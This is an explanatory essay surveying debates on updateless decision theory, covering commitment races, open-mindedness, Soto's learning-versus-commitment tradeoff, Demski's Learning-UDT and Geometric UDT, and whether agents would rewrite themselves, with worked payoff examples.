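An agent that is EA-OMU today may not stay that way, since it may come to think that it would do better by binding itself to a known policy from now on. The authors believe that at least one of three conditions must hold for it to want this:

- Staying open-minded takes more computation.
- The agent expects that staying open-minded could give it beliefs or preferences that it does not now endorse.
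- Others respond differently to open-minded and closed-minded agents, all else being equal. For instance, they may find a closed-minded policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment.

Commitment races make the third condition a serious concern, because others can study a fixed plan more easily than one that may change when its owner thinks of something new. An open-minded agent could therefore face the same pressure to commit early that open-mindedness was supposed to make less harmful. A proper analysis has been left for later work, because it requires a model of what an agent believes about its own future beliefs, including beliefs about things it has not yet conceived of.

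### Facts the agent could work out

Macé and colleagues' largest omission is logical uncertainty, an agent's uncertainty about facts it could work out by thinking. They set aside how to choose priors over such facts, whether to update on them, and how to make sense of questions like "what would have happened if this digit of pi had been odd?"

Suppose an agent first hears of the trillionth digit of pi at the same moment it sees a proof that the digit is even. Someone then offers the agent the bet from the arithmetic version of counterfactual mugging. Becoming aware of the question is awareness growth, so the agent should revise its prior, but it should leave out the proof, which is evidence. It has to work out how likely it would have thought an even digit was if it had known of the question but not the answer. A probability of one half seems reasonable for a digit of pi, but nobody has a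 general method for assigning such probabilities. In the comments, one author discussing a similar case agreed that this is a problem, but pointed out that it affects every decision theory that relies on logical priors.

The definitions of open-minded updatelessness cover an agent thinking of a new possibility, but not working out its consequences. This gap matters a great deal for commitment races, because an agent that thinks of a new bargaining strategy usually also works out how well it would do. Kokotajlo noted in the comments that going updateless about observations deals with only part of the problem, and he questioned whether one can cleanly separate observed evidence from what an agent works out for itself. Abram Demski later extended open-mindedness to learning more generally in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, whereas Martín Soto argued that open-mindedness leaves the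 basic conflict between committing and learning in place.

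## Soto's case that updatelessness trades learning against commitment

Open-minded updatelessness is meant to let an agent commit early and still benefit from what it thinks of later. The AI researcher Martín Soto doubts that any theory can fully deliver this. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (February 2024), he argues that an agent acts better the more it learns, but that others can steer it once its actions depend on what it learns. He was responding to a claim he had heard in discussions of bargaining between superintelligences, AI systems far more capable than any human. The claim was that these systems will avoid such problems simply by being updateless.

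### The same choice for every fact

In counterfactual mugging, an updateful agent that sees heads stops caring about what would have happened on tails. Soto compares this to a change in the agent's goals, because the agent was maximizing over two possible worlds and now maximizes over one. Its earlier and later selves therefore work against each other. An updateless agent keeps giving weight to both worlds, so its heads self can cooperate with its tails self. Soto calls this advantage "strategicness".

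Soto calls a decision theory dynamically stable if an agent using it never gains from binding its later self, and he thinks only a completely updateless theory meets this standard. Philosophers usually use a weaker standard, dynamic consistency, which requires only that an agent never depart from its own plans. An agent that foresees it will refuse to pay after the coin toss, and plans accordingly, is dynamically consistent, but it would still gain from binding itself before the toss. A commenter who pointed out this difference also asked whether instability in Soto's sense is really a defect, or whether Soto assumes the point in dispute by defining stability this way.

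Calculation creates the same conflict as observation. An agent that expects the arithmetic version of the mugging has a reason not to work out the trillionth digit of pi, or at least not to let the answer affect what it does. But knowing the digit might help the agent in ways it can't foresee.

Suppose the agent is equally likely to face that mugging or a quiz that pays $1,000 for saying correctly whether the digit is odd or even. If it learns the digit and acts on it in both cases, it gets $1,000 from the quiz and nothing from the mugging, an average of $500. If it never learns the digit, it averages $500 by guessing in the quiz and $450 from the mugging, for an overall average of $475. It could average $725 by resolving in advance to use the digit in the quiz but ignore it in the mugging.

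Soto accepts that an agent can escape in this way if it knows exactly where a fact will help and where it will hurt. Real agents usually don't know this, because they cannot list the situations they will face or even everything they might learn. So before they understand what depends on a fact, such as a digit of pi or the truth of Fermat's Last Theorem, they have to decide whether to let it affect their choices. There are endless ways to be partly updateless, and they can't all be ranked from less to more updateless. For example, one agent might update on coin tosses but not on arithmetic, while another does the reverse.

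Hardly anyone will ever face counterfactual mugging, but Soto thinks equivalent situations are normal when agents bargain. In Chicken, for example, a driver who bases her choice on what she learns about the other driver gives him control over her move. Soto is unsure how many agents would have beliefs that make it seem best to commit before thinking further, and he expects most strategic thinking to be safe. But he worries that an agent might notice early on that there is a race to commit, while it still has wild opinions about important things.

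One reader objected that updateless programs cannot race, because each is only discovering a decision its code already determined. Soto replied that neither program knows in advance what either will decide, so each has to reason under uncertainty. If one believes that the other will simulate it and respond as profitably as possible, it has a reason to choose aggression after very little thought. It would have no such reason if it believed the other's move was completely independent of its own.

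### Learning everything and then deciding what to use

Soto argues that an agent can't avoid this tradeoff by learning as much as possible and then ignoring whatever it would be harmful to act on, because the same problem arises for the procedure that chooses which facts to use. If that procedure depends on everything the agent has learned, others can steer the agent by influencing what it learns. If the procedure depends on none of what the agent has learned, the agent is still being updateless.

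For example, suppose a driver sees the other throw out his steering wheel and then decides whether to take this into account. If she does because a crash now looks certain, he has got what he wanted. If she would have ignored whatever she saw, she was committed to driving on all along, and looking made no difference.

A procedure can also fall between these two cases by depending on only some of what the agent has learned. But the agent then has to choose which parts to use, and the same problem applies to that choice. One reader suggested several designs that would protect software from harmful knowledge, and Soto answered that they all have this problem. The reader had already agreed that ignoring a fact is easy but knowing when to ignore it is hard.

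Functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT, has the same problem. An FDT agent chooses as though it were setting the output of a computation that its copies and predictors may also run. To do this, it needs a prior over how computations affect one another, and it chooses the action that is best according to that prior. Soto points out that an FDT agent with limited knowledge can fall into a commitment race if its prior at the time favors committing without further thought.

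He and Demski tried to go further by building learning into their theory from the start. They used logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them with more computation. The resulting agent's beliefs about logic change over time, but the theory left what to update on as a "free parameter", so it did not determine which of those changes should affect the agent's policy.

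Soto mentions two other approaches. A researcher who writes as Diffractor had unpublished results suggesting that updateless policies are not that hard to compute and eventually earn good payoffs. But these results assume that the world contains few "information traps", facts that it is harmful to learn. Daniel Herrmann would stop talking about counterfactuals and be completely updateful, which means giving up the gains from cases like counterfactual mugging. Soto treats his failure to find a solution as only weak evidence that none exists. He puts more weight on the reasons he found for the failure, which suggest that the conflict arises whenever learning is combined with game theory.

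### Open-mindedness as a standard

Soto thinks open-minded updatelessness does not remove the trade-off. It explores which partial commitments look good given people's current knowledge of game theory, which is itself just a prior. An agent that resolves to revise its plan whenever it thinks of something new is betting that such learning will do it more good than harm. He notes that others still disagree.

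Jesse Clifton, who co-wrote the proposal, partly agreed but said this does not undermine open-mindedness as a normative criterion, a standard for what an agent ought to do. If the agent knows of specific reasons why staying open-minded could be harmful, such as other agents that might punish it, and gives these reasons enough weight, the criterion can itself recommend that it stop being open-minded. If it knows of no such reasons, Clifton thinks it would be arbitrary to believe that staying open-minded does more harm than good, so continuing seems reasonable.

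The two positions are largely compatible, since Clifton addresses how to judge a policy and Soto addresses how an agent can find a good one when thinking is risky. But an agent that knows of no specific danger may still have a general reason to be suspicious of new ideas, because it knows that others could benefit from giving them to it.

In another discussion, Clifton was sympathetic to the idea that a limited agent should act on its best estimate of the expected utilities an ideal agent would calculate, including those of different policies for handling its own reasoning. He admitted that it is very unclear how to form such estimates, but added that the same is true if the ideal agent is updateful.

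### Yudkowsky's defense of updatelessness

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and helped to develop FDT, commented that he did not recognize updatelessness in the description of an agent afraid to learn. He wrote that, for an updateless agent, learning just means reacting to new information as its past self would have wanted. If its past self would have wanted it to drive on even after seeing the other driver throw out his steering wheel, it can safely look, because what it sees won't make it swerve. The agent may pass up the option that looks best in its actual situation, but it never accepted choosing that option as the principle of rational choice. Yudkowsky allowed an exception for a perverse opponent that punishes the agent merely for knowing something, but he thought no opponent should be able to profit from such punishment.

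Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn new things, and said that his talk of "scared" agents had been a caricature. Such an agent can use its prior to plan for an action to depend on a fact it will learn later, as in the plan to use the digit of pi only in the quiz. But it has to judge in advance which facts its actions should depend on, and how. Letting its actions depend more on what it learns helps it respond well in some situations but exposes it to exploitation in others. No rule can make this choice independently of the agent's beliefs, so an agent with a poor prior may choose badly.

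Yudkowsky's description fits an agent that has already found the best policy for every situation, and such an agent can learn anything safely. A limited agent still has to find that policy by thinking, which is a kind of updating, and he does not explain in his comment how long it should think before settling on a policy.

Soto also worries that updateless agents with different priors may clash when they meet, because each may follow the policy that its own prior favors. Agents with different ideas of fairness could clash in much the same way. He had read no convincing argument that most superintelligences would converge on beliefs that let them coordinate. He suspects that updateless agents would do worse on average in complex environments, because they would miscoordinate more and sometimes get stuck with bad priors.

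Greater intelligence might not solve this. As a Go system improves, it can beat humans more easily, but not copies of itself. Soto thinks bargaining is more like playing against a copy, because smarter agents can find better ways to coordinate but also better ways to trick each other for a slightly larger share. Agents could still end up coordinating if their ability to coordinate grows much faster than their ability to trick each other, but that is an extra assumption.

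Another commenter proposed a way for an updateless agent to study its opponent safely. The agent first tries to agree on a fair joint plan, such as tossing a coin to decide who swerves. If it finds that the other driver has already committed to driving on, it drives on too, with a probability just high enough that the other driver would have done better by cooperating. With the Chicken payoffs used earlier, the coin toss is worth 3 to each driver. If the agent drives on with probability *q*, a driver who always drives on gets 5 − 14*q* on average, which is less than 3 when *q* is above 1/7. Carrying out this threat leaves the agent worse off than swerving, since at *q* = 1/7 it gets about −0.4 on average instead of 1.

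Soto shared the intuition that giving way is not always best, but asked why the other driver would cooperate. The other driver might instead punish any idea of fairness too far from his own. Looking for a joint plan also means thinking about what the other driver will do, and an agent in a commitment race may judge in advance that such thinking is too risky.

### Updating on computations but not on observations

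One compromise is to update on one's own computations but not on observations, a position Demski tentatively took in 2019. A commenter who proposed this under Soto's post argued that such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly, so commitment races would end reasonably. The agent could still cooperate in the kinds of prediction problem common in the real world. It would do badly in the arithmetic version of counterfactual mugging, but the commenter thought such cases were rare. If they did come up, the agent could use a commitment device, such as building another agent.

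Soto first objected that there is no sharp distinction between computation and observation. He cited the philosopher W. V. Quine, who rejected the division of truths into those that depend only on meaning and those that depend on facts about the world. The proposer didn't see the difficulty, since one can define an agent that updates only on its internal calculations, given a prior over possible universes and a channel through which observations arrive.

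That definition gives a way to classify information, but it can have odd results. An agent that computes the digit of pi itself and finds that it is even will refuse to pay the mugger, while one that reads the answer off a calculator will pay. Soto was unsure whether the philosophical problem matters in practice, and set it aside by assuming that all the relevant superintelligences would classify information the same way.

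His second objection, which worried him more, was that other agents might not accept the compromise. If he were very sure that all of them would forgo the advantages of being updateless about logic, he would do the same. But some may start with very different priors and commit before they have thought enough to agree. Saying that everyone should use the correct decision theory doesn't help, because they may disagree about which one is correct. A commitment device doesn't solve the problem either, because the agent has to choose its commitment before it has thought much, and may choose badly.

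The proposer asked why it would matter if some agents were updateless about logic, and wanted a realistic bargaining example in which this is useful. To the proposer, Soto's discussion of bargaining seemed to show instead that being updateless about logic can lead to terrible decisions. The proposer was willing to lose some value for a simpler theory. Soto was short of time and left the questions for a conversation in person.

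In Chicken, an agent that updates on its own reasoning will sometimes work out that its opponent is committed to driving on. It will then swerve and get 1, when a fair coin toss would have given it 3 on average. But if the opponent really won't swerve, refusing to give way would get the agent −9. So the compromise protects an agent from the worst outcome but makes it lose regularly to stubborn opponents.

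### What superintelligences would do

Soto's doubts about superintelligences largely concern when they could safely stop learning. An agent that has thought about commitment races for three seconds has little idea what it would miss by committing to aggression. Humans know more, but if they fixed their prior today, they might still miss things that matter greatly in bargaining between superintelligences. Even a superintelligence might have the same problem, because it would have to deal with others as complex as itself.

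Agents might still find useful rules of thumb, for example that ideas of a certain kind are usually safe to explore. Soto thinks practical measures like this could conceivably reduce the problem to almost nothing, though he is not sure he is that optimistic.

Competition might also favor agents that keep learning. Soto compares updateless agents to gamblers who always maximize their expected wealth. Suppose a gambler can make repeated even-odds bets, each with a 60 percent chance of winning. Staking everything each time maximizes her expected wealth but leaves her with a 99.4 percent chance of losing it all within ten bets. Under the Kelly criterion, a rule for maximizing long-run growth, she would stake only a fifth of her wealth each time. Agents that bet everything on their priors might likewise die out. But updateful agents might lose most of their resources to exploiters, and Soto considers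 it unclear which effect would dominate.

He concludes by assessing four claims about superintelligences:

- Most of them will converge on the same neatly specified level of updatelessness.
- This level will be high.
- They will all be able to reason from behind roughly the same veil of ignorance, setting aside what they know about their own position, and so trade acausally with all kinds of intelligences, including humans.
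- When they interact causally, they will be able to coordinate easily and from the outset, without commitment races, on outcomes that cannot be improved for one party without harming another.

Soto denies that this is "very likely", meaning more than 80 percent, and considers it unlikely, meaning less than 50 percent. It is unclear whether these figures apply to each claim or to all four together. The difference is large, because four independent claims that are each 80 percent likely have only a 41 percent chance of all being true. He later commented that successful coordination in causal interactions might be one of the likelier items on his list. The figures are his personal judgments and do not come from a model.

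Soto also doesn't think strong updatelessness would be good news, at least as people now understand it, since it would complicate bargaining. He suggests that if developers saw a new AI system about to make a naive commitment, they could first teach it about ideas they were already fairly confident were safe, such as safe Pareto improvements.

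## Demski's attempts to join updatelessness with learning

Soto thinks the choice between committing and learning is unavoidable. Demski agrees that an agent cannot fully do both, but he hopes to find a general rule for combining them. He argued for such a rule in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (August 2024) and proposed a specific one in 2025. Macé and colleagues had let an agent revise its prior when it thinks of something new, whereas Demski worries more about far-fetched possibilities that were in the prior all along.

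### Lizard World

People who say that UDT pays in counterfactual mugging usually assume that nothing else in the agent's prior affects the decision. But a real agent has to learn what situation it is in, which requires a broad prior, one that gives some probability to a great many possible worlds. The Solomonoff prior, for example, favors worlds generated by short programs but covers every world that a computer program could generate, including some very strange ones.

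Suppose an agent's prior gives equal probability to Earth and to Lizard World, where the lizards value updateful behavior for its own sake. They reward any agent whose policy matches an updateful agent's, including how it would act on Earth. The agent finds itself on Earth and faces counterfactual mugging. A policy of paying on heads is worth $450 on Earth but forfeits the reward in Lizard World. If the reward is worth more than $450, UDT refuses to pay.

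UDT still weighs the two worlds by their prior probabilities, even if the agent is now certain that it is on Earth. If Lizard World's prior probability were only one in a million, a reward worth about $450 million would have the same effect.

A commenter objected that other imaginary worlds might punish whatever the lizards reward, so the effects could cancel out. Demski conceded he had overstated the problem, but he did not expect everything to cancel. He still thought such worlds would often influence a UDT agent with a broad prior more than its knowledge of its own world would, unless someone had designed the prior to prevent this.

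His other example is a counterfactual mugging that never ends. The person with the coin comes back every week and asks for another $100, always based on the original toss. Had the coin landed tails, she would have paid $10,000 for every week the agent would have paid her. Under the prior, each week's deal is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, so UDT pays forever. Demski expects many people to feel foolish about paying by the hundredth week, especially if the bet is on a digit of pi. Several readers did not feel that way, and one said it was just a single mugging with a recurring payment. Demski came to think that the example persuades only people who already share his intuition, and that Lizard World is the better example.

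### Two definitions of learning

Let P₀ be the agent's prior, and let Pₙ be what the prior would become if the agent updated it on everything observed up to time *n*. Demski defines two ways in which an agent might count as learning:

- **Learning-UDT.** For every *n* there is a time tₙ after which all of the agent's decisions maximize expected utility according to Pₙ.
- **Eventual Learning.** At each time *t* the agent follows UDT with the prior P_f(t), where f(t) increases without limit as time passes.

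Eventual Learning permits a wide range of agents, including a fully updateful one, for which f(t) = t. Demski wants an agent that updates more slowly. Suppose the agent always uses the beliefs it would have had a hundred weeks ago. If it faces a new coin every week, those beliefs still give the coin even odds, so the agent pays every time. If it faces the same old coin every week, it pays for about a hundred weeks and then stops. It also stops caring about Lizard World a hundred weeks after ruling it out.

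Learning-UDT is much more demanding because the agent's later decisions must be best according to both P₀ and every later Pₙ. No agent can manage this in the weekly mugging, where P₀ favors paying forever and the updated beliefs favor refusing. An agent can satisfy Learning-UDT only if its prior gives little weight to such cases, in which outcomes in one possible world permanently depend on what happens in another.

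Demski compares this restriction to a common assumption in learning theory, that the world contains no traps from which an agent can never recover. He admits that reality does not rule out weekly muggings or Lizard Worlds. He also leaves open whether any prior is broad enough for an agent to learn about problems like counterfactual mugging while still satisfying Learning-UDT. He uses Eventual Learning mainly to show that a UDT agent can refuse to learn in ways that seem bad, and he does not firmly endorse it as a requirement of rationality.

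### Do ordinary Bayesians have the same problem?

One commenter asked why this is a special problem for UDT. An ordinary Bayesian might believe in a God who never intervenes on Earth but rewards people after death for not eating apples, and so might avoid apples for life. A reasonable prior would presumably make such a God very unlikely, and it could do the same for the lizards.

Demski replied that updateful agents can deal with such hypotheses in ways that UDT can't. They can lower a hypothesis's probability as evidence comes in, and people can correct their estimates of how good various outcomes would be. Neither helps a UDT agent, because it keeps using the original probabilities. A prior that favors simple hypotheses might penalize an arbitrary rule about apples, but Demski doubted that it would do much against the lizards. They may reward behavior in many worlds, in which case the hypothesis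 doesn't need to single out Earth. He was less sure of this last point, because if the lizards can offer only a limited amount, the share that depends on Earth might be small.

This reply works best for worlds that evidence can rule out. An updateful agent that finds itself on Earth can ignore Lizard World, but it will see little evidence against a God who acts only after death.

### Safe and unsafe updates

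Soto objected that an agent cannot tell in advance which updates are safe. Demski had suggested that an agent should be updateful about which beliefs it endorses, but Soto saw no reason others could not exploit that kind of updating too. He proposed studying the particular priors humans have and the dangers of their actual environment instead of looking for a general formula.

Demski was willing to assume away such exploitation when proving theorems, as long as the resulting theory behaved fairly sensibly without that assumption. He also thought an agent could get some of the benefits of both approaches by paying only some of the time. In his example, the agent starts with $500 and faces five muggings that all depend on one coin toss. It chooses the policy that maximizes the product of its final wealth on heads and on tails. This is the Nash bargaining solution between its two possible selves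 if both would end up with nothing when they fail to reach a deal.

| Times the agent pays | Final wealth on tails | Final wealth on heads | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The best policy is to pay twice, but this depends on what counts as having no deal. An agent that always refuses keeps its $500 either way, so $500 seems at least as natural a starting point as zero. From that starting point, the heads self loses from any payment and gains nothing in return, so the agent never pays.

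Soto answered that someone with five cakes can eat some and keep the others, but still can't both eat and keep the same cake. Likewise, in each mugging the agent still has to choose between acting on what it knows and acting on its prior. Demski replied that the two views are compatible, since his own is mainly about repeated situations. They still disagree about whether general theory can help with the choice. Soto expects more from messy, practical work, while Demski thinks theorems with unrealistic assumptions can still get the main picture right, as Newton's theory of gravity did.

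Another commenter favored the compromise of being updateless about physics but not about logic. The commenter believed that a formal version would imply something like Eventual Learning, but had not proved this.

### Would the agent rewrite itself?

An agent that satisfies Eventual Learning gives up the main advantage claimed for UDT. It can foresee that it will one day stop paying in the weekly mugging, so it has a reason to rewrite itself before then. Demski considered this objection in 2024 and replied that he knew of no theorem showing that UDT "tiles" either, meaning that an agent using UDT would not want to change it. He expected an agent with a broad prior to rewrite itself out of ignorance.

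One commenter thought that UDT probably doesn't tile, at least in its evidential form, in which agents treat their choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. The commenter drew on *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, in which Finnveden argues that an agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) would build a successor that tries to benefit those whose choices were correlated with the original agent's, and ignores the successor's own new correlations. For example, the choices of a human who programs an AI may be correlated mostly with those of other humans and evolved species. A thousand years later, the resulting superintelligence's choices may be correlated mostly with those of other superintelligences. The human would not want it to act on correlations the human does not share.

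Demski replied that every tiling result needs assumptions, and that he would rule this case out by assuming that a later choice has the same correlations as an earlier decision to force it. The commenter agreed that this would probably work but considered it a big assumption.

In March 2025, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) supplied the missing theorems in *Understanding Trust*, proving several under different assumptions. The simplest concerns Dai's later version of UDT, which chooses a whole policy at once. The theorem assumes that the world is "fair", meaning that an agent's expected utility depends only on its outward behavior. For any policy that involves self-modification, another produces the same behavior without it. For example, a robot could pretend to rewire itself and then act just as the rewired robot would have. In a fair world the two policies are equally good, so the agent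 never strictly prefers to modify itself.

The three authors found this unsatisfying because the agent makes all its decisions in one calculation and never has to trust a later self whose choices it cannot predict. They therefore proved a second result for Dai's first version of UDT, which chooses one action at a time. It requires stronger assumptions:

- Each self-modification changes only one response, and does not force further modifications.
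- Modifying itself to take an action later is worth as much as pretending to do so and then taking that action anyway.
- The agent knows that its later self will follow the same decision rule.
- The best action chosen on its own is also the best one when the agent considers two decisions together.
- The agent can judge how good its best later action will be without knowing which action it is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

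The second assumption appears to exclude the commenter's counterexample, in which a choice made now and the same choice made later have different correlations. The theorems also don't solve the Lizard World problem. The lizards reward outward behavior, so their world is fair in the required sense, and a UDT agent could obey them forever without wanting to change itself. Such an agent is stable by the standard of its own prior, but that prior may still be bad.

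Demski and his co-authors address bad priors separately. They call the prior of an agent that has not yet had time to think "terrible", and would like such an agent to act as if it had updated whenever that is advantageous. In one of their examples, UDT already does this for observations. A predictor runs a counterfactual mugging with a biased coin, where every bias is equally likely. It asks the agent for $10 on heads, and gives it $100 on tails if it would have paid on heads. The predictor first shows the agent some practice tosses. If it then considers only what the agent would have done after seeing those tosses, the agent should pay unless the chance of heads is above 10/11. After ten practice tosses that all land heads, the chance is 11/12, so the agent should refuse. But if the predictor averages over everything the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the practice tosses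 and pay.

A UDT agent takes evidence into account when the predictor does. Nobody yet knows how to get the same result for an agent's own thinking, partly because it is unclear what would count as an observation in that case.

### Puppies and rainbows

Demski's 2025 proposal grew out of an exchange about the right prior for an AI. Suppose designers have narrowed the prior that humans endorse to two candidates, and only the AI will be able to find out which is right. Acting on a mixture of the two might be catastrophic, so the designers would want the AI to update on which one is right. Demski concluded that people should treat their own priors the same way, since they too are still working out which one to endorse.

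The commenter cousin_it doubted that this requires updating. Suppose one envelope contains $100, another costs whoever opens it $10,000, and a long computation would reveal which is which. A UDT agent will do the computation and open the right envelope, because that was the best policy from the start. If it has no time for the computation, it will open neither.

Demski's *Geometric UDT* (November 2025) describes a case where this does break down. An AI knows that humans value either puppies or rainbows and gives each a probability of one half. It will learn the answer within three seconds of being switched on. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Making the wrong thing is worth nothing. The best policy is to make whatever humans turn out to value, which has an expected value of ½ × 100 + ½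 × 90 = 95.

Now suppose that, under each hypothesis, humans also care about what happens in the other world. If humans value puppies, they value the puppies the AI would have made in rainbow-world as much as those in their own. Demski calls these hypotheses "nosy neighbors", a name he credits to Diffractor. He thinks they are hard to rule out and that human values may be like this. For instance, someone might care about the results of a computation that simulates the other world.

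| Policy | Expected value, plain version | Expected value with nosy neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what humans value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what humans do not value | 0 | 95 |

With nosy neighbors, UDT always makes rainbows, however clearly the AI can see that humans value puppies.

### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski proposes treating the hypotheses as parties to a bargain. If they reach no deal, the agent follows the updateful policy π_b, under which each hypothesis gains influence as evidence supports it. Otherwise it chooses the policy π that maximizes the product, over all hypotheses Hᵢ, of

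E[U | Hᵢ, π] − E[U | Hᵢ, π_b].

Each factor is a policy's gain over the updateful policy under one hypothesis, and no gain may be negative. A commenter noted that without this condition, a policy that did worse than the updateful policy under two hypotheses could score well, because the product of two negative numbers is positive.

With nosy neighbors, the updateful policy gives the puppy hypothesis 90 and the rainbow hypothesis 100. Always making rainbows would give them 0 and 200, which the rule forbids because the puppy hypothesis would lose 90. No other policy gives one hypothesis more than the updateful policy does without giving the other less, so the agent has no reason to leave the updateful policy, under which it makes what humans value. But making the opposite in each world also gives the hypotheses 90 and 100, so value learning works only if the agent breaks ties in favor of the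 updateful policy.

The rule departs from that policy when both hypotheses can gain. Suppose puppies are so easy to make in rainbow-world, and rainbows in puppy-world, that filling either universe with what humans there don't value produces 300 units of value under the other hypothesis. If the AI does this in both worlds, the puppy hypothesis gains 210 and the rainbow hypothesis gains 200.

Such a policy is still the best one according to some prior, though not necessarily the agent's original one. Demski calls the original prior "honest" and the one that results from the bargain "fair". The fair prior prevents the agent from completely ignoring the correct hypothesis, which it could do under the honest prior.

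### The cost in counterfactual mugging

Demski does not apply the finished rule to counterfactual mugging, but the result follows if heads and tails count as separate hypotheses. The updateful policy is to refuse, which yields nothing under either hypothesis. Paying would gain $1,000 under tails but lose $100 under heads, and the rule allows no losses. The agent therefore refuses, even though UDT's willingness to pay in this case was the usual argument for adopting UDT.

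Demski had noticed the difficulty in 2024, when he wrote that the self that pays has nothing to gain from bargaining. He imagined that it might agree to pay as part of a larger deal. The rule allows this. If a second person offers the same bet on the same toss with heads and tails reversed, an agent that accepts both gains $900 however the coin lands, so it pays.

The answer also depends on how the agent divides up its prior. If it treats "a fair coin decides" as a single hypothesis covering both results, paying has an expected value of $450 under that hypothesis, so the agent pays. Demski suggests raising each gain to the power of the hypothesis's probability, which makes the division matter less. But this doesn't help here, because paying still loses money under the heads hypothesis. The agent still has to decide which uncertainties to be updateless about, and it now does so by choosing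 what counts as a separate hypothesis.

The rule also gives an odd result in the Lizard World case. If Earth and Lizard World are separate hypotheses, the rule stops the agent from obeying lizards whose demands would make Earth worse off. But the original lizards reward updateful behavior, which is already the fallback. Paying the mugger would forfeit that reward, so the agent refuses, as it did under ordinary UDT.

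### Objections to Geometric UDT

A commenter thought that always making rainbows is the right answer with nosy neighbors. If what each hypothesis values does not depend on which world is real, there is no point in finding out, and the AI should make whichever takes fewer resources. Demski agreed that this would be right if humans wanted an even split between puppies and rainbows. He had in mind a case where humans have definite values but do not know what they are. Always making rainbows would then be an avoidable catastrophe if they valued puppies. The commenter replied that this distinction seems to disappear when each hypothesis values outcomes in both worlds.

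According to Demski, the disagreement is about whether to maximize expected value by one's current estimate or to choose what one knows is better by one's true values, whatever they are. His rule guarantees a better result by those values only when compared with the updateful policy. If humans do value rainbows, it gives them 100 when they could have had 200. The rule is a form of insurance, so someone who cares only about expected value has no reason to adopt it.

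Another commenter suggested changing the AI's goal instead. Designers could tell the AI to make its own actions fit the values it observes, without asking it to promote those values everywhere. This change would remove the nosy neighbors from its goal, but if human values do extend to other worlds, it would also leave out part of what humans want.

Demski himself raised a more technical problem. Suppose two of the hypotheses are exact opposites, so that any gain for one is an equal loss for the other. Every permitted policy must then give both a gain of zero, which makes the whole product zero. The rule can no longer distinguish the updateful policy from one that would benefit every other hypothesis. If the prior is so broad that every hypothesis has an exact opposite, which he expects to be common with machine learning, no policy can improve on the updateful one without making some hypothesis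 worse off. He suggests that the agent might then have to bargain on behalf of a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, which its designers would choose so that it very probably included human values.
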